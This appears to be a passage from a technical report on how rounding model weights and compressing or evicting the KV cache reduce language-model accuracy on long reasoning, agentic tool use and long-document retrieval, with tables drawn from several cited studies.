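An error in a key's length matters because it multiplies the token's score. If a decompressed key is 20% too long, a score of 5 becomes 6. Softmax is exponential, so the token's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A few such errors outweigh many small ones. Muller and colleagues found that restoring the worst 5% of errors to full precision brought the model's predictions closer to the original than restoring the other 95% did.

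Per-channel scales allow these errors because all the tokens in a group share them, whatever the size of each token's key. KVarN applies a rotation that spreads outliers across channels, then adds a second scale for each token. Muller and colleagues tested it at 2 bits on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. On 500 mathematics problems, the model scored 84.9% with a 16-bit cache, 74.4% with KIVI and 84.8% with KVarN. A 4-billion-parameter model benefited less, scoring 82.6% with a 16-bit cache, 77.8% with KIVI and 79.2% with KVarN.

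### Measured losses from rounding the cache

Rounding the cache to 8 bits loses little accuracy, at least on short answers. Zhang and colleagues took Huawei's 7-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), then also rounded its cache to 8 bits (W4A8KV8). The table shows how much of the BF16 model's accuracy each version kept on the same five multiple-choice tests as before.

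| Rounding method | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| SpinQuant | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| FlatQuant | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| AWQ | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| SmoothQuant | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| GPTQ | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Scores hardly changed for three methods and fell by between 1 and 2 points for three others. FlatQuant's slight gain suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are noise. Even the largest drop, for GPTQ, is only about one more wrong answer per hundred questions. But the model generates very little text in these tests, so errors have little chance to accumulate.

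Scores on longer answers stay fairly close to 16-bit levels when the cache is compressed to 4 bits. Xia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks with KIVI at 4 bits. It stayed within 2 points of its 16-bit score on five of them and scored 6 points higher on the sixth, the 2024 AIME. A difference of that size can be chance, since each AIME has only 30 problems. Li found losses of up to 5.5 points with the same method across three reasoning models.

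Losses become large below 4 bits. Liu and colleagues had already found marked losses at 3 bits, and Muller and colleagues reported results for TurboQuant, a 3-bit method. TurboQuant lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 61.1% to 48.9%, even though it left the first and last two layers at 16 bits. A host could easily switch it on because it is included in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.

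Xia and colleagues, some of whom work for the hosting company Together AI, tested 2-bit caches on three sizes of Qwen3. They let each model write up to 32,768 tokens per problem and averaged its scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME over repeated runs.

| Model | 16-bit cache | KIVI, 2-bit | KIVI, 2-bit, first 32 tokens at 16 bits | Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 54.7% | 62.7% | 65.2% |
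| Qwen3-14B | 75.0% | 62.2% | 68.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.1% | 65.2% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

KIVI lost about 13 points on average. Ramachandran and colleagues measured the same loss with two other models, which had 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Keeping the first 32 tokens at 16 bits recovered a third to a half of the loss and took almost no extra memory. Models tend to give the opening tokens a lot of attention whatever they are, so errors there affect almost every later step. Kitty also keeps the opening tokens at 16 bits, stores the one-eighth of key channels with the largest average values at 4 bits, and lost only 2.7 to 3.7 points.

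Here too, a larger model can lose fewer points. On four benchmarks with answers of at most 4,096 tokens, KIVI at 2 bits lowered the average score by 15.8 points for Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3.

Most of the damage from compressing the KV cache seems to happen while the model is writing its reasoning. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason through AIME problems with a full cache, then compressed the cached reasoning and let the model write only its final answer. With a 2-bit KIVI cache it scored 67.4%, the same as with the full cache. Xia and colleagues used the same model and method but had the model write its reasoning from the 2-bit cache, and its score fell by 14 points. The two experiments differ in other details, but the contrast fits Muller and colleagues' account of errors that accumulate from one token to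 the next.

### What eviction does

An eviction method has to predict which tokens the model will need later. The simplest method keeps a sliding window of the most recent tokens. Others keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far, but this can fail when the model needs a fact it has not used for a long time.

Gould and van den Hengel (2026), in *Back from the Future*, propose evicting tokens that the model could have predicted from the text after them, arguing that these tokens carry little extra information. They compared this rule with several others, and with keeping the full cache, on 90 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B made one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Each eviction rule cut the cache back to 4,096 tokens at regular intervals.

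| Method | Correct | No answer within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 50.0% | 46% |
| Sliding window | 26.7% | 70% |
| Most attention in the last layer | 14.4% | 83% |
| Most accumulated attention (H2O) | 33.3% | 58% |
| Least predictable from later text | 36.7% | 57% |
| Least predictable, faster approximation | 28.9% | 66% |

Even the best method lost 13 points, and much of the loss came from attempts that never reached an answer. Of the attempts that reached one, about 92% were correct with the full cache and 79% to 89% with eviction. These figures somewhat understate the harm to finished answers, because the problems a model still finishes under eviction are probably easier.

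Deleting cached tokens also does harm after the model has finished reasoning. In Ai and colleagues' experiment, cutting the cached reasoning to 256 tokens left accuracy between 15% and 50%, depending on the method. Correct answers were often poorly supported too. With SnapKV, one of the more accurate methods, a language model judge found faulty or missing reasoning behind 66% of the correct answers, compared with 4% for the full cache. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would not measure this damage.

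### More tokens or more precision

A host with a fixed amount of memory for each request can keep a few tokens in the KV cache at 16 bits, or several times as many at 2 to 4 bits. Li compared the two options in October 2026, using three reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four mathematics and science benchmarks.

Each head had a memory budget for generated text equal to 512 or 1,024 tokens at 16 bits, and the prompt stayed in the cache at full precision. With rounding, the smaller budget holds 1,411 tokens at 4 bits or 2,412 at 2 bits, after setting aside space for scales and a short stretch of recent text at 16 bits. Both approaches used the same rule to choose which tokens to evict. Li chose the number of bits for each model and budget by testing 2, 3 and 4 on a separate set of 60 problems.

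Keeping more tokens at lower precision scored higher than keeping fewer at higher precision in 17 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and cache budget, by 17.4 points on average. The gap was widest for Qwen3-8B, which scored 65.4% on the 2025 AIME with a full cache. With the larger cache budget, it scored 11.7% with 16-bit tokens, 50.4% with 4-bit tokens and 62.9% with 2-bit tokens. Changing the eviction rule made much less difference than storing more tokens.

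One reason is that even a perfect eviction rule loses information. In a preliminary test, Li assumed that the software knew in advance which tokens the model would attend to. Keeping only the best tenth of them still lost about 13% of the later attention. A model keeps returning to its intermediate results as it reasons, and it can often still use a result stored at 2 bits, but not one that has been evicted.

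Eviction also made the model run out of tokens more often. With the smaller budget, 91% of Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME problems reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 40% when Li kept more tokens at 2 bits and 10% with the full cache. In one of these attempts, the model worked out the key probability within the first tenth of its output, then kept rechecking it in slightly different words until it reached the limit. Li suspects that eviction removes the record of each check, so the model repeats it, but has not tested this.

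Fewer bits are not always better. A Llama-based model with the smaller budget scored 53.3% on the 2024 AIME at 4 bits and 45.8% at 2 bits, although it got stuck less often at 2 bits. At about 1 bit, every model's performance collapsed. Li also used very tight budgets and simulated the rounding in software. A host with room for a third of the full cache would do better to round everything to 4 bits and evict nothing, which lowered scores by at most 5.5 points in the same study.

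Results for methods that combine quantization with eviction can be hard to reproduce. Ramachandran and colleagues store different parts of the reasoning at different precisions and gradually evict the older parts. They report almost no loss of accuracy with under 5% of the original cache. Li rebuilt their method from the published description, and Qwen3-8B scored only 27.5% on the 2025 AIME with the larger cache budget. Ramachandran and colleagues used other models and have not released their code, so some of the gap may come from the reconstruction.

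The two studies also differ on answer length. Ramachandran and colleagues found that rounding alone made outputs up to 5.1 times as long and that eviction did not lengthen them. In Li's tests, outputs under eviction were 1.1 to 2.0 times as long as with the full cache. Longer outputs use up some of the memory saved and are more likely to hit the output limit.

### Why an evaluator can miss a compressed cache

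Cache precision is set separately from weight precision. In the notation W4A8KV8, the last number could change to 4 or 16 without changing the first two. A host that lists a model as "fp8" may mean only the weights. A host could also truthfully advertise BF16 weights while storing the cache at 4 bits or evicting most of it, and an evaluator who compared the advertised precision with the model's native precision would find nothing wrong. Even a comparison with a reference deployment is hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows both deployments' cache settings.

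Short tests are unlikely to expose the problem either. A method that keeps 4,096 tokens, for example, evicts nothing from a 500-token exchange. An endpoint could match the original model on hundreds of multiple-choice questions and still score more than 10 points lower on problems that need 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

When the loss does appear, it can look as if the host set the output limit too low, because a stuck attempt also ends without an answer. Raising the limit can help tell the two apart. When Li raised it to 38,912 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 22 of the 49 attempts it had left unfinished with a full cache. With the smaller cache budget and eviction alone, it finished only 2 of 437.

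None of these experiments used a commercial endpoint, so they do not show how often hosts compress the cache this heavily. Two-bit caches are probably rare, since Muller and colleagues noted in June 2026 that public serving software did not yet support them. An evaluator is more likely to encounter an 8-bit or 4-bit cache. A large drop in score with either of those would suggest badly chosen scales or faulty software.

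## Loss of accuracy on hard reasoning tasks

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and on competition mathematics the working often runs past 10,000 tokens. Rounding can cause an error at any of those tokens. Measured accuracy losses at 4 bits are larger on hard problems than on easy ones, but they are far smaller than predicted by a simple calculation in which even a tiny error rate ruins most long answers.

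### The compounding argument

Suppose rounding causes a fatal error, one that makes the final answer wrong, with probability p at each token, independently of every other token. An answer of n tokens then survives with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p, the chance of an error that ruins the answer at each token, is 0.0001, a 1,000-token answer avoids such an error 90% of the time and a 20,000-token answer only 14% of the time. This would explain why tests with short answers show so little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument, warning that errors accumulate over a long chain of thought.

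Their own results show that this value of p is much too high. One 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 61.7% on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics exam, both at 16 bits and with its weights rounded to 4 bits by AWQ. If its answers were 10,000 tokens long, the formula predicts that only 37% of the correct ones would remain correct after quantization, for a score of about 23%.

A smaller p might still fit. *ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a 14-billion-parameter model eight times on each of the same 120 problems, in BF16 and with weights, activations and KV cache all in the 4-bit format NVFP4, and grouped the answers by length.

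| Answer length in tokens | BF16 accuracy | 4-bit accuracy | Points lost | Share of BF16 accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8,000 | 92.1% | 84.6% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 55.1% | 48.5% | 6.6 | 12% |
| 16,000 to 24,000 | 21.9% | 14.7% | 7.2 | 33% |
| 24,000 to 32,000 | 12.9% | 6.3% | 6.6 | 51% |

As a share of the answers the model could get right, the loss grows steadily with length and roughly follows the formula with a p between 0.00001 and 0.00003. The loss in points is the same at every length, which taken alone would suggest that errors don't compound. The comparison is loose because harder problems get longer answers, so the groups differ in difficulty as well as length. The last row also has only 16 correct answers in BF16 and 6 at 4 bits.

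The formula also doesn't account for models recovering from errors, which they often do. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers inserted errors into the reasoning of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases on grade-school word problems, usually without mentioning the error, and in 41% to 59% of cases on harder problems. A quantized model may recover less easily from errors caused by rounding, because the same rounding affects the steps it would use to recover.

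### Which tokens matter

A single p also assumes that an error does equal harm at any token. Lee and colleagues tested this by separating the tokens a model is sure of from those it is unsure of. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model gives it. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. In more than 1.5 million tokens of AIME reasoning, the low-entropy tokens were mostly digits and mathematical operators, while the high-entropy tokens were mostly connecting phrases, where several continuations would be acceptable.

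Rounding mostly changes the model's first choice at high-entropy tokens, where near ties occur. To find out whether those changes cause the wrong answers, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the logits while unquantized models solved problems from the 2025 AIME. At each step, they disturbed either the quarter of token choices with the highest entropy or the quarter with the lowest. Each logit Z at a selected position became

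Z × (1 + ση)

where η is a random draw from a bell curve and σ sets the strength of the noise.

Noise on tokens predicted with low confidence changed the wording a good deal but had much less effect on accuracy. Noise on tokens predicted with high confidence sharply lowered accuracy in every model tested. A wrong digit makes everything calculated from it wrong, while a different connecting phrase usually leaves the solution intact.

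Because the noise only imitates rounding, it can show that errors at confident tokens harm accuracy, but not how often quantization causes them. The researchers therefore also had a BF16 copy of the model and a copy with MXFP4 weights write answers together, each choosing some of the tokens. On one AIME problem, the BF16 copy was right in 6 of 8 attempts. The combined answers were right in 4 of 8 attempts when the 4-bit copy chose only the uncertain tokens, and in 1 of 8 when it chose only the confident ones. The 4-bit copy working alone was right in 3 of 8, more than when it chose only the confident tokens, which shows how much chance affects results from eight attempts.

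Rounding to 4 bits can cause errors even on tokens the model predicts confidently. Such a token usually remains the most likely choice, but reasoning models usually draw each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, and rounding flattens the probabilities. If the correct digit's probability falls from 98% to 94%, it is still the most likely choice, but the chance of drawing a wrong token triples from 2% to 6%.

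Greedy decoding removes this risk. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 4-bit rounding lowered the score by 11 to 15 points without greedy decoding and by 8 to 15 points with it, depending on how much extra training the model had received. But greedy decoding also lowered the unquantized model's score by 5 to 14 points, so it is a poor remedy.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* instead attributes much of the lost accuracy to tokens the model is uncertain about. In up to 52% of the quantized models' failures, the model reached the right answer in its working but did not give it as the final answer. It wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", started a new line of reasoning and did not return to the right answer. Penalizing such words reduced these errors by up to 58%.

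The two studies may describe different failures, one in which a wrong digit makes the working incorrect and another in which a needless "wait" keeps the model from stopping. Random noise is also about as likely to remove a "wait" as to add one, so the noise experiment could miss a consistent bias towards hesitation.

### Losses by precision, model and difficulty

Liu and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, testing seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six are *distilled* models, made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The seventh, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason through reinforcement learning.

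Each model took five tests and could write up to 32,768 tokens per question. AIME-120 contains the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, MATH-500 mixes easier and harder competition problems, and GSM8K has grade-school word problems. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench requires working programs. The table gives the change in the average score, in points, for the best rounding method at each setting.

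| Model | BF16 average | W8A8KV8 | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 48.7% | +1.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −1.3 | −11.0 | −10.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 63.3% | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 | −10.4 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 71.9% | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −4.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 74.5% | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
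| QwQ-32B | 78.0% | +1.2 | −0.1 | −2.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 | −0.8 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 59.7% | +0.8 | −1.6 | −13.4 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −5.8 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 74.1% | +0.4 | −2.6 | −7.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 | −3.4 |

Liu and colleagues call an accuracy loss of up to 1 point lossless, 1 to 3 points fair, and 3 or more risky. By that standard, 8-bit quantization throughout is lossless for every model, and so is a 4-bit cache for the models with 14 billion parameters or more. Four-bit weights are lossless or fair, while 3-bit weights are risky for most models. Larger models in the Qwen family tend to lose less accuracy, but the largest model in the study lost more from 4-bit weights than any of the others.

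The table somewhat overstates how well quantized models perform, because it shows the best of two or three methods, chosen on the same tests. The FlatQuant method produced every figure in the last column, where weights, activations and cache are all at 4 bits. Converting the same models to MXFP4 after training lowered their scores by 12 to 60 points.

Quantizing the cache can be just as damaging when the method doesn't suit the model. QuaRot, which did well on the larger models, cut the accuracy of the two smallest Qwen models from 48.7% to 2.5% and from 63.3% to 6.3% with a 4-bit cache. The cause was large constant offsets in the keys, as in Li's tests. A variant of KVQuant, another method, avoided the drop by rounding the keys before the model added the offsets.

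Accuracy also depends on the sample text used to tune the rounding. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.3% when the rounding was tuned on Wikipedia articles and 38.1% when it was tuned on mathematical reasoning.

Quantization reduces accuracy more on harder problems. With W4A4KV4, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4.2 points on AIME-120, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.0% to 25.0% on AIME-120 and from 94.6% to 82.8% on MATH-500, but only from 91.4% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues summarize the difference as up to four times as much degradation on hard tasks, but it is much larger for the 7-billion-parameter model.

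Difficulty and length are again hard to separate, because the models wrote longer answers to harder problems. Either way, evaluators can't infer much about performance on a hard test from a good result on an easy one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, converting the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model to MXFP4 lowered its score by 6.5 points on AIME-120 and by 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

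Liu and colleagues also conclude that distilled models tolerate rounding better than models trained by reinforcement learning. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 15 points on AIME-120 and the distilled Qwen model of the same size lost 10. They suggest that imitating a stronger model produces more stable internal representations.

The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one pair of models, and which model loses more accuracy depends on the quantization method. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, QwQ lost only 0.8 points on the same problems, while the distilled model lost 4.2. QwQ also lost less with 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache (W4A4KV4). Knowing how a model learned to reason therefore doesn't help much in predicting its loss.

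### Careless rounding at 4 bits

The methods in that study all account for outliers to some degree. Lian and colleagues included plain rounding to the nearest value, which needs no sample text and is the cheapest option for a host. They quantized only the weights, in groups of 128, and tested newer models, including two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Their benchmarks included MBPP, which involves writing short Python programs, and HellaSwag, which involves choosing the sentence that best continues an everyday description.

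| Model and precision | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MBPP | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BF16 | 76.7% | 70% | 92% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4, plain rounding | 50.0% | 58% | 65% | 91% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4, GPTQ | 73.3% | 68% | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT4, AWQ | 80.0% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT3, GPTQ | 63.3% | 52% | 88% | 92% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, INT3, AWQ | 20.0% | 44% | 41% | 89% | 48% |
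| Qwen3-30B, BF16 | 86.7% | 71% | 89% | 97% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B, INT4, plain rounding | 83.3% | 70% | 93% | 95% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B, INT3, AWQ | 73.3% | 64% | 74% | 96% | 56% |

Plain INT4 rounding lowered the small model's AIME and MBPP scores by 27 points each, while its HellaSwag score hardly changed. AWQ, at the same number of bits, caused no visible drop on either of the harder tests. Someone who tested the plainly rounded model only on HellaSwag would miss these losses.

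Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because the samples are small and every result comes from one greedy run. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the apparent gain from AWQ is a single extra problem. The other benchmarks used 100 questions each, so a score of 70% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The drop under plain rounding is 8 problems out of 30, and it is unlikely to be chance because the drop on MBPP is equally large.

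Plain rounding barely reduced the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but other large models can lose more. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped substantially under plain 4-bit rounding on two other benchmarks, and dropped less with GPTQ.

### Longer reasoning after quantization

Quantized reasoning models often write more before they answer. Lian and colleagues call this token inflation, and measure it by comparing the average length of the reasoning before and after quantization on the same questions:

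inflation ratio = (average length when quantized − average length in BF16) / average length in BF16 × 100%

For the two Qwen3 models, the average ratio over six reasoning benchmarks ranged from 3.7% to 43.0% at INT4, depending on the method, and from 19.0% to 292.1% at INT3.

Quantization can lengthen a model's reasoning without lowering its accuracy. Under plain INT4 rounding, the 30-billion-parameter model's average reasoning length on LiveCodeBench rose from 15,374 tokens to 28,088, while its score went from 21% to 22%. The same model's reasoning lengthened more on questions the BF16 version had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong, so longer reasoning is not just a by-product of failure. On MBPP, 3-bit GPTQ copies took more reasoning steps and repeated themselves more.

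Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that using 4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache or 8 bits throughout left answers about as long as in BF16. They saw longer answers only under aggressive settings such as 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout (W4A4KV4), and mostly in the smallest models. The two groups agree that 3-bit weights can lengthen answers but disagree about 4-bit weights.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of methods. The two largest average increases at INT4, 42.5% and 43.0%, came from plain rounding, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The more careful methods produced average increases of 3.7% to 14.4% at INT4, and the smallest of these are easy to miss in a chart of average lengths.

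The two studies also used different models, decoding methods and output limits. Liu and colleagues sampled tokens at random, while Lian and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can make a model more prone to repeating itself. The earlier study limited outputs to 32,768 tokens, so it could not measure any growth beyond that, whereas the highest average in the later study was 61,590 tokens. The inflation ratio also gives each benchmark equal weight, so a large relative increase on short answers can raise the average considerably. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

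### How longer reasoning lowers the score

Extra tokens make inference slower and more expensive, but they lower a score only if something stops the model before it finishes. Most evaluations limit output length, and an answer cut off at the limit usually counts as wrong.

A model that solves five problems in BF16 with 6,000, 9,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 15,000 tokens scores 100% under a limit of 16,000 tokens. If quantization makes every answer 20% longer, the lengths become 7,200, 10,800, 14,400, 16,800 and 18,000. The last two answers now exceed the limit, and the score falls to 60% even though the model could still solve every problem. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, the score would not have changed.

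A token limit cuts off answers to the problems that need the most reasoning, so it produces the same pattern of scores as a real loss of ability on hard questions. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B's reasoning averaged 21,307 tokens in BF16 and 30,924 with 3-bit AWQ weights. A limit of 32,768 tokens would therefore cut off many of the 3-bit model's answers.

A higher token limit doesn't help if the model is no longer making progress. *STEPQuant* (2026) describes tests on models that replace much of the KV cache with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates at every token. When the researchers rounded this state uniformly to 4 bits, a Kimi model averaged about 63,400 tokens per AIME problem under a limit of 65,536, so nearly every answer must have reached the limit or come close to it. Accuracy was near zero. The researchers' own method, also at 4 bits, kept the reasoning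 close to its normal length.

Asking the model to be brief is not a reliable fix either. Lian and colleagues told a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps. Its reasoning on MBPP became 30% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

Changing the sample text used to guide rounding worked much better. For 3-bit GPTQ copies of the same model, replacing Wikipedia articles with the model's own mathematical reasoning raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average length of reasoning from 30,000 tokens to 12,000. A host that used ordinary web text for this step could therefore lose accuracy and truncate more answers.

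### What training with rounding recovers

All the losses described so far come from rounding a model after training. Training with simulated rounding can remove most of them. In Lian and colleagues' tests, a 3-bit Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 68% accuracy with 9,500 tokens of reasoning, compared with about 73% and 8,500 tokens in BF16.

Lee and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model further on written-out solutions to mathematics problems, first in BF16 and then, reusing some of the same solutions, with the rounding simulated. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded confidence at low-entropy tokens, where they had found the harm in their noise experiment. The resulting model scored 68.0% on AIME-120 with MXFP4 weights. The original model had scored 56.8% in BF16 and 50.4% after ordinary conversion to MXFP4.

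Much of that gain came from the additional training, so the fairer comparison is with a BF16 model given the same amount. That model reached 65.5% at best, so the 4-bit weights caused no loss of accuracy. Standard quantization-aware training, without the two changes, reached 62.3%. Losses measured on converted models are therefore a poor guide to models with a native precision of 4 bits, such as gpt-oss-120b.

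### Tool use and coding agents

Quantization may change how a model fails even when it lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu (2026) found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points in five models with 4-bit NF4 weights, but that the share of wrong answers a language model judge classified as skipping steps rose from 44% to 78% in one 3-billion-parameter model.

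The effects of quantization are harder to see in agents, because agents can try again after a mistake. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested agents on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. 4-bit rounding raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls that named an unavailable tool from 19.5% to 38.3% in the telecom tasks. Its score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode. When the researchers counted every episode with more than two failed calls as a failure, the gap between the two versions widened from 1.3 points to 16.7. The measured loss from the same rounding could therefore depend on how many failed calls a benchmark allows.

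Coding agents can also compensate by running their programs and correcting them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models a tool for running Python and tested them three times on each of 115 competition programming problems. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ weights.

The models reached their answers differently when quantized. In BF16, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 17 correct solutions without running code and 10 with code. With AWQ, it produced 0 and 25. The best model solved 13.9% of the problems in BF16 and about 11% when quantized. Because the test was so hard, it solved too few problems to show whether this drop of roughly a fifth was a real loss of accuracy.

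Accuracy losses become clear below 4 bits. On BFCLv4, a test of tool use over several turns, Lian and colleagues measured 52.1% for Qwen3-4B in BF16, 50.9% with 4-bit GPTQ weights and 31.4% with 3-bit weights. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 55.9%, 54.1% and 47.3% at the same three precisions. Some models keep their accuracy at lower precision. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish, found that one 7-billion-parameter model's results were flat within noise from 8 bits down to 3 and collapsed at 2 bits.

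Long programming tasks can reveal damage from quantization that competition mathematics does not. Tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark take an agent about 150 tool calls on average. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares published results for Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model. One 3-bit copy scored 96.9% on AIME, compared with 97.7% for the BF16 original, but completed only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. The original solves nearly every AIME problem, so for this model AIME has become one of the easy benchmarks on which quantization hardly shows.

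The same model keeps most of its agentic performance when quantized to about 4 bits. An NVFP4 copy solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the BF16 version, and two other copies solved 90% and 93% as many.

Three-bit quantization can preserve accuracy if the rounding suits the task. Kim's company, Nari Labs, tuned its own quantized copies on tokens that the BF16 model had generated during agent sessions, and gave more bits to the parts of the model where errors did the most harm. The BF16 model solved 44 of 113 DeepSWE tasks, the 3-bit copy solved 47, and a 2.5-bit copy solved 46. At 2 bits, the number of tasks solved fell to 33 and the AIME score fell to 86.0%.

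Kim is promoting this method. The results are not directly comparable with the 63% figure, because the tests behind that figure used different agent software and more attempts per task. Each of Kim's copies had only one attempt per task, so a difference of two or three tasks is meaningless, but the drop at 2 bits is large enough to be meaningful.

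## Loss of accuracy on long documents

In tests on long documents, a model reads 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and may need only a few words to reply. Unlike in competition mathematics, where questions are short and answers are long, the model writes too little for errors to build up in its reasoning, but it has to find a few relevant tokens among all the others. Models do this about as well at 8 bits as at 16. With 4-bit weights, some quantized models that are nearly perfect at 8,000 tokens lose almost half of the original model's accuracy at 128,000.

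### Finding a few tokens among many

RULER, a benchmark from NVIDIA, hides short facts in long filler text. In its simplest task, one sentence links a name to a value, and the model has to report the value when given the name. Harder tasks add decoy sentences, use random 32-character codes as values, or require several values linked to the same name. The evaluator chooses the length of the text and can test the same kind of question at 8,000 or 128,000 tokens.

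To answer, an attention head has to give the relevant tokens a large share of its weight. Longer texts make this harder because softmax gives every irrelevant token a small share too. If one relevant token's score is higher than the scores of n irrelevant tokens by a lead of s, its weight is

e^s / (e^s + n)

If the relevant token's attention score is 12 higher than every other token's, it gets 95% of the attention weight among 8,000 other tokens and 56% among 128,000. If rounding reduces that lead to 11, the weight falls by 7 percentage points, to 88%, in the shorter text and by 24 points, to 32%, in the longer one.

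Rounding also disturbs the attention scores of irrelevant tokens, and a longer text has more of these tokens whose scores could rise by chance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 8,000 errors will be about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 128,000 will be about 4.4.

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on a quantized model. Real attention scores are not equal, and a model has many heads that can compensate for each other's errors. The main experiments on long documents counted correct answers and did not record attention weights, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

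### Retrieval losses by length and method

The most detailed measurements are in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025), which tested two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and three Qwen-2.5 models (7, 32 and 72 billion). Each model ran in BF16 and in five quantized versions. One version used FP8 for weights and activations. The other four quantized only the weights, to 8 bits with GPTQ, to 4 bits with GPTQ, to 4 bits with AWQ, and to NF4 with the bitsandbytes library.

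For RULER, the researchers used three retrieval tasks at 8K, 64K and 128K tokens, with 100 questions per task and length. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. They also fitted a statistical model that estimates the odds of a right answer from the rounding method and the text length, allowing for differences between models and tasks. Its coefficients imply these accuracies for a typical model:

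| Version | 8K tokens | 64K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | 77.9% | 60.2% |
| INT8 weights, GPTQ | 99.2% | 77.7% | 58.7% |
| FP8 weights and activations | 98.4% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| INT4 weights, AWQ | 99.2% | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| INT4 weights, GPTQ | 98.3% | 71.5% | 45.9% |
| NF4 weights, bitsandbytes | 99.2% | 63.6% | 32.4% |

The raw averages showed slightly smaller losses, with the largest drop, at 128K, being 23 points rather than the 28 implied here. Neither 8-bit version differed from BF16 by a statistically significant amount at 64K or 128K. AWQ's loss was significant only at 128K, while the losses for 4-bit GPTQ and NF4 were significant at both lengths.

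NF4 did worst even though its levels suit most weights better than INT4's, probably because bitsandbytes rounds the weights as the model loads and uses no sample text to limit the errors. Bitsandbytes is also the default 4-bit option in the widely used Hugging Face software, so a host that uses the default may get the version that handles long inputs worst.

Losses varied widely between models. At the two longer lengths combined, NF4 lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B by 30.7 points, Qwen-2.5-7B by 29.7 and Qwen-2.5-32B by 15.7. GPTQ at 4 bits lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 21.2 points. Larger models generally lost less, but Qwen-2.5-72B lost 10.3 points under 4-bit GPTQ. Results on one retrieval test also don't carry over to another. On a multilingual version, NF4 was the best method for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered the score of Llama-3.1-70B by 59 points.

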